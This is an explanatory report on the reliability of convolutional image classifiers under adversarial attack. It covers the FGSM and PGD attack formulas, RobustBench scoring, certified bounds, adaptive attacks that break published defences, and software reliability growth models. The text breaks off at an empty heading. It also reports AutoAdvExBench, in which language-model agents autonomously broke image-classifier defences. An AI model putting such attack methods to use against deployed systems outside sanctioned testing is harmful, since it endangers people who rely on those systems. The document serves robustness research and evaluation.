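# Measuring the reliability of convolutional-network perception under adversarial inputs

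## What reliability means for an image classifier under attack

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that assigns a label to an image, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", by applying small filters across it. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the filters, adjusting them until the network's labels match those people gave to a large set of example images. Some cars, trains, aircraft and robots rely on such networks for perception, where a wrong label can lead to a collision.

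Reliability engineers measure how dependable equipment is by its chance of failure per use or its rate of failure per hour. They developed their methods on hardware and later on conventional software. Image classifiers add a complication because someone can deliberately alter an image, often too slightly for the eye to notice, so that the network mislabels it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attacks that researchers have demonstrated under real-world conditions, including some that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

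### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a CNN as a grid of numbers, with one or more numbers for each pixel. A convolutional layer turns this grid into a new one. For each position, it multiplies the numbers at a few fixed offsets from that position by learned weights and adds the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner of the image responds to the same edge anywhere else. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each sum. After several such layers, a final layer combines the results into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

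Training uses a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives image x a low score for its correct label y. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker can use the same software to hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel.

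### Adversarial inputs, FGSM and PGD

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the network mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image, obtained by maximising the network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple arithmetic explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and adds the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for an image with many pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random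 noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a whole network in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker keeps only its sign and moves every pixel value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attack may make, and it is meaningful only with a norm (a rule for measuring the change) and a pixel scale. FGSM uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to change the label a photograph of a panda received from GoogLeNet, a large CNN of the time. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixels, a CNN misclassified 87.15% of the test images in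 CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. It gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so a user could not have spotted the errors from its confidence.

FGSM aims at speed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that it does not look for the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches harder by taking many small steps:

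xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Each step has size α, and the projection Π brings the image back within ε of the original if a step moves it farther away. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from two small-image datasets, and they did not rule out rare inputs with higher loss that gradient-based attacks fail to find. A network that withstands PGD has therefore passed a hard test, but this does not prove that no harmful input exists within ε of the original.

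Some evidence suggests that the weakness comes from the architecture itself. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for CNNs with random weights that sort inputs into two classes, one gradient step flips the label of a given input with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input with N values, the step is about 1/√N as long as the input, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √N is about 388. The proof covers only untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, which excludes the common ReLU function, and it does not establish how much training helps.

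### Failure, conditions of use and exposure

A trained CNN that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always gives the same image the same label. We can still speak of its "chance" of failure, for the reason Littlewood (2000) gave for conventional software in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. A program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. This uncertainty comes from the program's environment, and it forces engineers to use probabilities.

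Measuring reliability requires a definition of failure, and some wrong labels matter more than others. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where mistaking red for green endangers people while other errors only hurt performance. Attacks can also make it unclear what the correct label of an altered image is. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) altered pictures of house numbers towards a chosen wrong digit. A strong enough attack reduced measured accuracy to zero, but by then the pictures had become legitimate examples of the chosen digit, so the network was labelling them correctly. Small perturbations mostly avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that, in the real-world datasets examined,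 images of different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times ε, the perturbation limit commonly used in robustness studies. The original label therefore still holds within ε.

The figure also needs stated conditions of use. Littlewood stresses that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that testers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A set of clean photographs and a road with doctored signs are different environments. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore want the stated conditions to cover adversarial ones. The operational profile describes the conditions formally, as the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in use. Engineers usually have to estimate it from data.

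The last requirement is a measure of exposure, because ten failures in 500 images indicate a much less reliable classifier than ten in five million. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to the algorithm for a component and miles for a vehicle. They linked 72 of the 126 incidents in a public database of AI failures to reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. These counts show that harm occurs, but we can't calculate a rate from them because the database does not record how often the systems ran without incident.

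### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as one image or one encounter with a road sign. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. This measure suits equipment that acts when called upon. Littlewood's example is the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which was required to have a pfd of one in a thousand. For equipment that works continuously, engineers instead state a failure rate per hour, such as one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft flight control.

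For a classifier, Dong and colleagues count each input as one demand and call the result the probability of misclassification per input (pmi):

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

I(x) equals 1 if the network mislabels input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The integral, the pmi, is the total probability of the inputs the network mislabels. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao et al., 2020) points out that this is what machine-learning researchers call generalisation error, provided that the loss is 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one. The error rate on test images therefore estimates the pmi only if those images follow the operational profile.

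Some later cases involve a system's behavior over time and use the hazard rate, the rate of failure at a given time among items that have not yet failed. In the simplest case, the pfd is constant and demands are independent, so the chance of failing on the next demand, given no failure so far, is always the pfd. With a pfd of 2%, the chance of no failures in 100 demands is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

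The choice of demand can greatly change the failure probability. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analysed a CNN that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 camera frames and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The safety target allows 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai required the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of single frames. If frames fail independently, a network at that 10% limit has about a 5 in 100,000 chance of missing the sign in 7 or more of the 12 frames, so its failure probability is 10% per image but only about 0.005% per sign, well within the safety target.

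### Mixing clean and attacked demands

Pai's analysis assumes that no adversarial changes enter the image stream during pre-processing. To bring attackers in, let q be the share of demands that are attacked, p_clean the probability of failure on an ordinary demand, and p_attacked the probability of failure on an attacked one. The overall figure is a weighted average:

pfd = (1 − q) · p_clean + q · p_attacked

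Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of clean images and 60% of attacked ones. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the classifier's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.60, or 2.06%. If one in ten is attacked, the pfd rises to 7.8%.

| Share of demands attacked (q) | pfd | Share of failures on attacked demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.06% | 3% |
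| 1 in 100 | 2.58% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.80% | 77% |
| All | 60.00% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row. Its designers can measure p_clean, and they can measure p_attacked for a stated attack and perturbation size. They cannot find q by testing the network, because it depends on how many attackers there are, what they stand to gain and what access they have. The better repair depends on q. Halving the clean error lowers the pfd more than halving the attacked error does when q is below about 3.2%, and less when q is above that.

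A high p_attacked can also raise q, because news that an attack works may attract more attackers, whereas a faulty relay does not attract people who want it to fail. p_attacked is an average over the attacks people use, which may be weaker or stronger than those tested in the laboratory. One way to avoid guessing q is to set it to 1 and report the worst case, as benchmarks do with robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack. Anyone can reproduce the result, but it assumes that every image is attacked.

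The effect of an attack also depends on what counts as a demand. When each image was a demand, an attack on one in 1,000 barely changed the pfd. Now suppose each sign is a demand, the same error rates apply under Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 frames, and the attacker doctors the sign itself, so that every frame shows the alteration. If frames fail independently, the system misses about 67% of doctored signs and roughly one in a billion clean ones. With one sign in 1,000 doctored, the pfd per sign is about 0.067%, more than three times Pai's target, and almost all of it comes from the attack.

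### Three assumptions of independence

The last calculation assumed that clean frames fail independently, and reliability models make such assumptions in several places. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other.

The definition of pmi assumes that successive inputs are independent, like rolls of a die, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Camera frames violate this assumption even without an attacker, because each looks much like the one before. Pai concedes this and uses the independent-frame model only to set requirements, not to check that a finished detector meets them. If the detector missed a sign either in all 12 frames or in none, a 10% miss rate per frame would mean a 10% miss rate per sign, 500 times the target.

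An attacker makes the dependence between failures worse. A sticker on a sign stays there, so the same alteration appears in every frame from every passing vehicle. The network is also deterministic, so an image that fooled it once will fool it again, and an attacker who has that image can present it at will. After the first successful attack, the chance of failure on the next demand may rise from a few per cent to nearly 1. An average q of one in 1,000 can therefore include a single junction where q is 1 all day.

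Faults within one system can be nearly independent of each other, like misprints in a book. Finding a misprint on page 10 does little to help you locate the next, and correcting it leaves the others unchanged. Littlewood describes conventional software similarly, as having a finite number of faults that users encounter at random, each at its own rate. The rates differ hugely. In data he cites on nine IBM products, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. Reliability growth models, which forecast later failures from those found during testing and repair, are based partly on this description.

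Attackers search for faults, so they may find in an afternoon one that ordinary use would reveal once in 5,000 years. With a CNN, it is doubtful whether the failures are separate faults. A single method, FGSM, fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on nearly nine in ten images. They also trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM inputs with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, and its error on such inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This one change to the training removed most of the failures together, as one would expect if they had a common cause. When they trained on random noise of similar size, the error stayed between 86% and 91%.

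If two redundant alarm clocks run on separate batteries and each fails one morning in 100, for unrelated reasons, both fail on one morning in 10,000. Engineers multiply probabilities this way to justify backup systems. The calculation no longer holds if both clocks are plugged into the same socket, because a power cut would stop them together.

Adversarial inputs can make a classifier and its backup fail together. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the data, so an attacker may not need access to the backup. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this effect on two digit classifiers, one of them adversarially trained. Inputs made to fool the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and inputs made to fool the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on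 the ordinary one. Each network misclassified about 1% of clean digits, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on about one digit in 10,000. But if the ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made against it, as in the FGSM test, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 19.6% of the same inputs, both must have failed on at least 9% of them.

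## Benchmark accuracy under worst-case attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, which is their accuracy when every image is attacked. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial inputs had already been published, but it was often unclear which defences (methods for making a network harder to fool) worked, because a weak attack makes any network look robust. The team therefore runs one standard test on the networks that researchers submit.

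### Counting the images that survive

The main ranking uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes, such as "deer" or "truck". The perturbation limit is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which means an attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker also knows everything about the network, including its weights.

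The quantity behind the ranking is the minimum perturbation distance, ρ(x). This is the size of the smallest change that makes the network mislabel image x, or zero if the network mislabels it already. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images whose distance exceeds the limit:

A(ε) = (number of test images with ρ(x) > ε) / (number of test images)

A benchmark with a single ε measures one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Suppose the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is 7/255 for half of one network's images and 9/255 for the other half, while for a second network the two values are 1/255 and 30/255. Both networks score 50% at ε = 8/255. The first scores 100% at 5/255 and zero at 10/255, while the second scores 50% at both.

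Nobody can compute ρ(x) exactly for a large network, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. RobustBench instead reports robust accuracy, which it measures with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack from four methods. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search and the network's output scores instead of gradients. RobustBench runs them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to defeat, and counts an image as defeated if any of the four finds a wrong label within ε.

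An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, because different attacks may succeed on different images. The developers of one network from 2019 reported a robust accuracy of 66.9%. Its accuracy was 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8% under AutoAttack's four attacks run separately, and 26.9% under all four combined. Across 49 networks from published papers, AutoAttack produced a lower score than the developers' own tests for all but one, and for 13 the score was more than ten percentage points lower.

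RobustBench admits only networks on which these attacks are likely to work. Gradients with respect to the pixels must generally be nonzero, the same image must always produce the same output, and the network must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make harmful changes harder to find without removing them. AutoAttack issues a warning if the random search lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. A search without gradients should rarely do better than one with them, so such a drop suggests the gradients were misleading.

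### The best scores in 2026

In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack and 93.68% without one. Its developers used adversarial training and 300 million additional synthetic images. In the same ranking, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD inputs scored 44.04% under attack. An ordinarily trained network scored 0% under attack and 94.78% on clean images.

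Most entries score well below the top one. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 robust networks in this ranking averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack and 87.49% on clean images. Their accuracy on clean images was, on average, 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

RobustBench's published entry rules exclude defenses that use randomness, and a June 2026 paper shows why. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it with an edge-preserving filter. Under the standard AutoAttack, one of their smaller networks scored 58.28% without this step and 67.24% with it. Under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness, it scored 62.36% with the step, so less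 than half of the apparent gain remained. Stalder and colleagues place their best network second on AutoAttack and third overall, but RobustBench's rules would not admit it.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack that produces a wrong label proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one might succeed. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on A(ε), the true worst-case accuracy.

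Certification approaches the same number from below. A certification method calculates limits on the scores that the network could give to any image within ε of the original. If the correct class has the highest score throughout, no attack within ε can succeed on that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a correct label and such a proof. The calculated limits are usually wider than the true range of scores, so the method may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. This gives

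certified accuracy ≤ A(ε) ≤ robust accuracy

If an attack within the certified perturbation size caused a certified image to be misclassified, the proof or the software would contain an error. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than certified accuracy at every perturbation size tested, as expected.

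The two bounds can be very close. One RobustBench entry, a five-layer CNN trained to be easy to certify, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, so the worst-case result is unknown for only 40 of the 10,000 images. But the network labels just 44.73% of clean images correctly. The ranking gives no certified accuracy for the top network, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere up to 73.71%.

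Certified training has improved since, though slowly at this perturbation size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 35.84% certified and 53.69% clean accuracy at 8/255, and 65.08% and 79.21% at 2/255. The record at 8/255 may be higher, because *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) credits the best results at that size to a different family of methods, which limit how fast a network's scores can change with its input.

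Small differences between certified scores deserve some suspicion. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their random training seed. On a set of handwritten digits, the standard deviation of certified robustness across seeds was larger than the biggest improvement in any of the 11 papers surveyed. On a second dataset, Mars Frost, it was larger than the biggest improvement in all but one. Neither dataset is CIFAR-10, but a gain of a point or two from a single training run could easily be due to chance.

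### Scores that fall when attacks improve

An upper bound on worst-case accuracy can drop whenever someone finds a stronger attack, even if the network hasn't changed. In the best-known demonstration, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen using existing techniques, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline network without the defence. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

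Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. It shows that developers can follow good practice and still badly overestimate robustness. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces the network's activation function with one that disrupts gradients. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and repeating its random search from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.40%.

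More recent entries have lost less accuracy, but still enough to change the conclusions. Four of them add a component to a network that RobustBench also ranks by itself, so the component's gain is easy to calculate. MeanSparse damps small variations in a network's internal features, and the Neural ODE block processes features with a differential equation. One of the four comes from RobustBench's separate ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes.

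| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

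Under AutoAttack, every component seemed to improve accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Under stronger attacks, every modified network scored below the original. As a result, MeanSparse lost first place in both rankings. Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, still lists 75.28% as the highest score because it uses the AutoAttack column.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated and would always need careful tuning by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, has overturned part of that conclusion. It tested whether language-model agents could break image defences without help. The team selected 211 papers from more than 600,000 that described distinct defences with public code, and got the code for 46 of them to run. These yielded 51 real implementations, and the team added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.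 An agent received a defence's description and code and had to produce altered images that the defended network mislabelled.

In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defence implementations. In the conference version that July, an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13%, though the two were nearly level on the simplified ones. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but giving an agent the relevant paper raised its success rate little. A break counts only against the implementation tested, which may not have had the best settings. These mid-2025 results probably understate what current language models can do. If tailored attacks become easy to produce, a score that has survived only AutoAttack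 is weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2020.

### Robust accuracy as a reliability figure

Subtracting the top score from 100% gives 26.29%, which estimates p_attacked, the probability of failure on attacked demands, rather than the overall probability of failure on demand. Without knowing q, the share of demands attacked, readers cannot tell from the ranking which of two networks would fail less often in service. The ordinary network on RobustBench mislabels 5.22% of clean images and every attacked one, while the top network mislabels 6.32% of clean images and at least 26.29% of attacked ones. The ordinary network would fail less often unless attackers altered more than about 1.5% of the images. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.50% of clean images correctly, so if attacks always defeat it, the threshold rises to about 7%.

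Robust accuracy also doesn't reflect how a network is expected to be used. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images for each class, and the ranking gives every image the same weight. Croce and colleagues found that robustness varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under L∞ attacks. If a network withstands attack on 78% of the images in the other nine classes but only 35% of the deer, its robust accuracy is 73.7%, level with the top of the ranking. On a forest road where half of the images show deer, it would be 56.5%. Equal weighting also doesn't account for how serious each error is.

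Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that it needs no attack frequency, because it limits the damage that any attacker can do within the stated perturbation size. The argument is sound. Call an image vulnerable if ρ(x) ≤ ε. The network can fail on an image only if that image is vulnerable, whether or not anyone attacks it, so

pfd ≤ probability that an image met in use is vulnerable

The bound holds for any number of attackers with any level of skill. Unlike most reliability estimates, it doesn't require failures to be independent. An attacker who can recognise vulnerable images and alters only those will succeed every time, but total failures still can't exceed the number of vulnerable images.

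The reply, however, requires an upper limit on the share of vulnerable images, and attacks give only a lower limit. The top network's score means that at least 26.29% of the test images are vulnerable. Only certified accuracy gives an upper limit. That limit is 67.76% for the five-layer CNN, which misclassifies 55.27% of images even without an attack. The best method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lowers it to 64.16% at 8/255 and 34.92% at 2/255. By comparison, the Sizewell B protection system had to achieve a failure rate of 0.1%.

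The benchmark ceiling applies to a working system only if the test images represent those the system receives in use and the attacker cannot add inputs by presenting the same vulnerable image repeatedly. Even then, a sample of 10,000 images leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way.

The limit on perturbation size also excludes many physical attacks. A sticker on a road sign changes a small number of pixels by far more than 8 steps, so it exceeds the L∞ limit and a certificate for 8/255 does not cover it. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because the benchmark's perturbations may not represent all realistic threats.

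## How reliability growth models work and what they assume

A benchmark score describes one fixed version of a network. Developers who find failures usually retrain the network and test it again, and each round changes its reliability. Software engineers have modelled a similar cycle of testing and repair since the early 1970s with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the number of failures found so far and extrapolate it.

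In these models, a failure is a wrong result that a user could observe, and a fault is the mistake in the program that causes it. The models also need a measure of time. In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) favours the processor time spent running the program over calendar time, which ignores how heavily people use the program. For an image classifier, the number of images tested can serve as the measure of time. In the examples below, t counts test intervals of equal length.

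### Jelinski–Moranda: a fixed stock of faults

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first growth models in 1972. It starts with a program that contains N faults, each with the same constant hazard rate φ. In any short time dt, a fault that testers have not yet found causes a failure with probability φ·dt. A programmer then removes it at once, without adding a new one. After i − 1 repairs, N − (i − 1) faults remain, and their hazard rates add up to the hazard rate of the program:

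Z = φ · (N − (i − 1))

With 100 faults and φ = 0.1 per interval, the program initially fails at a rate of 10 per interval. After 50 repairs the rate is 5, and with one fault left it is 0.1. The time to the next failure is exponentially distributed with mean 1/Z, so the last fault takes ten intervals on average to appear.

To get a curve from this, divide the time t into n short steps. A fault stays hidden through one step with probability 1 − φt/n and through all of them with probability (1 − φt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−φt) as the steps get shorter. The expected number of faults found by time t is therefore

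m(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

### Goel–Okumoto: a random number of failures

*Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) bases its model on a non-homogeneous Poisson process (NHPP), in which the failure rate can change with time. The number of failures between times s and t has a Poisson distribution with mean μ = m(t) − m(s), and the counts in separate intervals are independent. The probability of exactly k failures is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!, so the probability of none is e^(−μ).

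The curve has the same shape as before:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of failures expected if testing went on forever, and b is the hazard rate of each fault. The slope of the curve is the failure rate, λ(t) = b(a − m(t)), which is b times the expected number of failures still to come.

If a = 100 and b = 0.1, the expected number of failures is 100 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 63.2 after 10 intervals and 66.7 after 11. The expected number in the eleventh interval is therefore 3.5, and the chance of none is e^(−3.5), or about 3%. Testing would have to run for about 69 intervals in total before the next interval had a 99% chance of no failures.

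Although the two curves match, the models give different forecasts when the observed count differs from the expected one. Suppose testers find 70 faults in the first 10 intervals instead of 63. Under Jelinski–Moranda, exactly 30 of the 100 remain, and the forecast for the next interval falls to 2.9. Under Goel–Okumoto with the same a and b, it stays at 3.5. Goel–Okumoto treats the initial number of faults as random, with a mean of 100, so a high count also suggests that the program had more faults to begin with. Because the initial number follows a Poisson distribution, this increase exactly offsets the additional faults removed, which is why the counts in different intervals are independent.

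Both models give every fault the same hazard rate, which can make them far too optimistic. If half of the 100 faults have a rate of 0.19 and half a rate of 0.01, the average is still 0.1, but about 30 faults remain after 50 intervals, compared with fewer than one if all the rates were equal.

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) describes a bound by Bishop and Bloomfield that avoids the problem. A fault with rate r is still present after t intervals with probability e^(−rt), so it adds r·e^(−rt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is small when r is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure, and also when r is large, because testers have almost certainly found the fault. It is largest at r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). With N faults at the start, the expected failure rate therefore can't exceed N/(e·t).

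For 100 faults and 100 intervals of testing, the bound is 0.37 failures per interval, or about one every three intervals. For the same case, the Goel–Okumoto model with b = 0.1 forecasts one failure in about 2,200 intervals. The bound still requires that the number of faults, N, is known, that the pattern of inputs is stable and that repairs work.

### Musa–Okumoto: no ceiling

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed an NHPP whose expected total grows without limit:

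m(t) = c · ln(1 + dt)

The failure rate is cd/(1 + dt), or equivalently cd·e^(−m(t)/c). Each expected failure therefore lowers the rate by the same percentage, so early repairs lower it most, as they would if testers found the faults that cause the most failures first. In Jelinski–Moranda, each repair lowers the rate by the same amount.

With c = 73.8 and d = 0.1355, this curve starts at the same rate as the Goel–Okumoto example, 10 failures per interval, and reaches the same total after 10 intervals, but the two curves diverge after that.

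| Test intervals | Expected failures, Goel–Okumoto | Expected failures, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 197.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 362.8 |

Ten intervals of real data would be too noisy to show which curve is right. Pai's survey quotes Brocklehurst and Littlewood's warning that no model is accurate in all circumstances, and that nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a given source of data.

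### A discrete model with covariates

The models so far use only the passage of time to explain the number of failures. That number may also depend on measured factors, called covariates, such as how hard testers work each week or how large an attacker's perturbations are in each round. Nagaraju, Jayasinghe and Fiondella include covariates in an NHPP with discrete intervals in *A Covariate Software Reliability Model and Optimal Test Activity Allocation*.

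Let hᵢ be the baseline hazard, the probability that a fault still hidden at the start of interval i shows itself during it under baseline conditions. The covariates xᵢ change this hazard through a multiplier:

gᵢ = exp(βxᵢ)

hazard in interval i = 1 − (1 − hᵢ)^gᵢ

The coefficient β measures the strength of the covariate, and with several covariates the exponent is the sum of their β·x terms. Setting g = 2 has the same effect as running the interval's baseline testing twice, because a fault must then escape twice to stay hidden. The probability that a fault first appears in interval i is its hazard there times the probability that it escaped every earlier interval:

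pᵢ = [1 − (1 − hᵢ)^gᵢ] × (1 − h₁)^g₁ × … × (1 − hᵢ₋₁)^gᵢ₋₁

The expected total number of failures after n intervals is ω(p₁ + … + pₙ), where ω, like *a* in the Goel–Okumoto model, is the number of failures that endless testing would reveal.

Suppose ω = 100 and h = 0.1 in two intervals, with g = 1 in the first and g = 2 in the second. The first interval has a hazard of 0.1 and should produce 10 failures, leaving 90. The second has a hazard of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and should produce 0.19 × 90 = 17.1 failures, compared with 9 without the extra effort. If g stayed at 1 and h were constant, the expected cumulative failures would follow a Goel–Okumoto curve with b = −ln(1 − h).

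The baseline hazard can also vary. Nagaraju and colleagues use one that starts at b² and rises towards b, which suits testing that begins slowly. They fitted the model to 17 weeks of software failures with three covariates: hours of execution, person-hours spent identifying failures, and computer hours spent identifying them. Without covariates, the squared errors between the curve and the cumulative failure counts summed to 208. Adding only person-hours reduced this to 26, and adding all three covariates reduced it to 12.

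Models that fit the data more closely did not always forecast better. On weeks left out of the fitting, the squared error was 3.99 without covariates, 0.96 with execution time and person-hours, and 11.12 with computer hours alone.

The forecasts also depended heavily on which covariates the model included. Nagaraju and colleagues calculated how to divide 39.6 hours of effort in the final week to find the most failures. With execution time and person-hours as covariates, the best division put every hour into execution, and the forecast was 5.30 failures. With all three covariates, the best division gave a forecast of only 1.55, so 39.6 hours of execution alone could give no more than 1.55 under that model. Testers actually ran the program for 7.6 hours that week. The exponential form makes such extrapolation risky, because a β that gives g = 2 at x = 1 gives g = 1,024 at x = 10.

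### A finite stock of faults

All of these models except Musa–Okumoto assume a finite total number of failures, written as N, a or ω. This total sets the ceiling of the curve and affects the failure rate, which is proportional to the number of failures remaining. Lyu reports that estimates of the total often go wrong in the exponential models. Sometimes the estimate barely exceeds the number of failures already found, which makes the program look almost free of faults, and sometimes it is infinite.

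In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a failure to particular lines of code and count the faults removed. But when a network mislabels an image, the error results from all of its weights together. Mislabelled images could be counted instead of faults, but their number, though finite, is far too large for testers to find them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8/255 allows each of them up to 17 settings, so one picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

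Retraining can change every weight, so it produces a network with its own set of mislabelled images. Failures found in the old network do not count towards the total for the new one. An attacker who computes gradients on the new network starts with this new set, and the failure count may not level off as the reliability growth curve predicts.

The Musa–Okumoto model removes the ceiling, but its failure rate still falls towards zero. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because some errors may be impossible to remove. They point to a model by Bastani and Chen that adds a second Poisson process with a constant rate. If that rate is 2 failures per interval, the chance of an interval without failures cannot exceed e⁻², or about 13.5%, however long testing and repair continue.

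### Faults that show themselves independently

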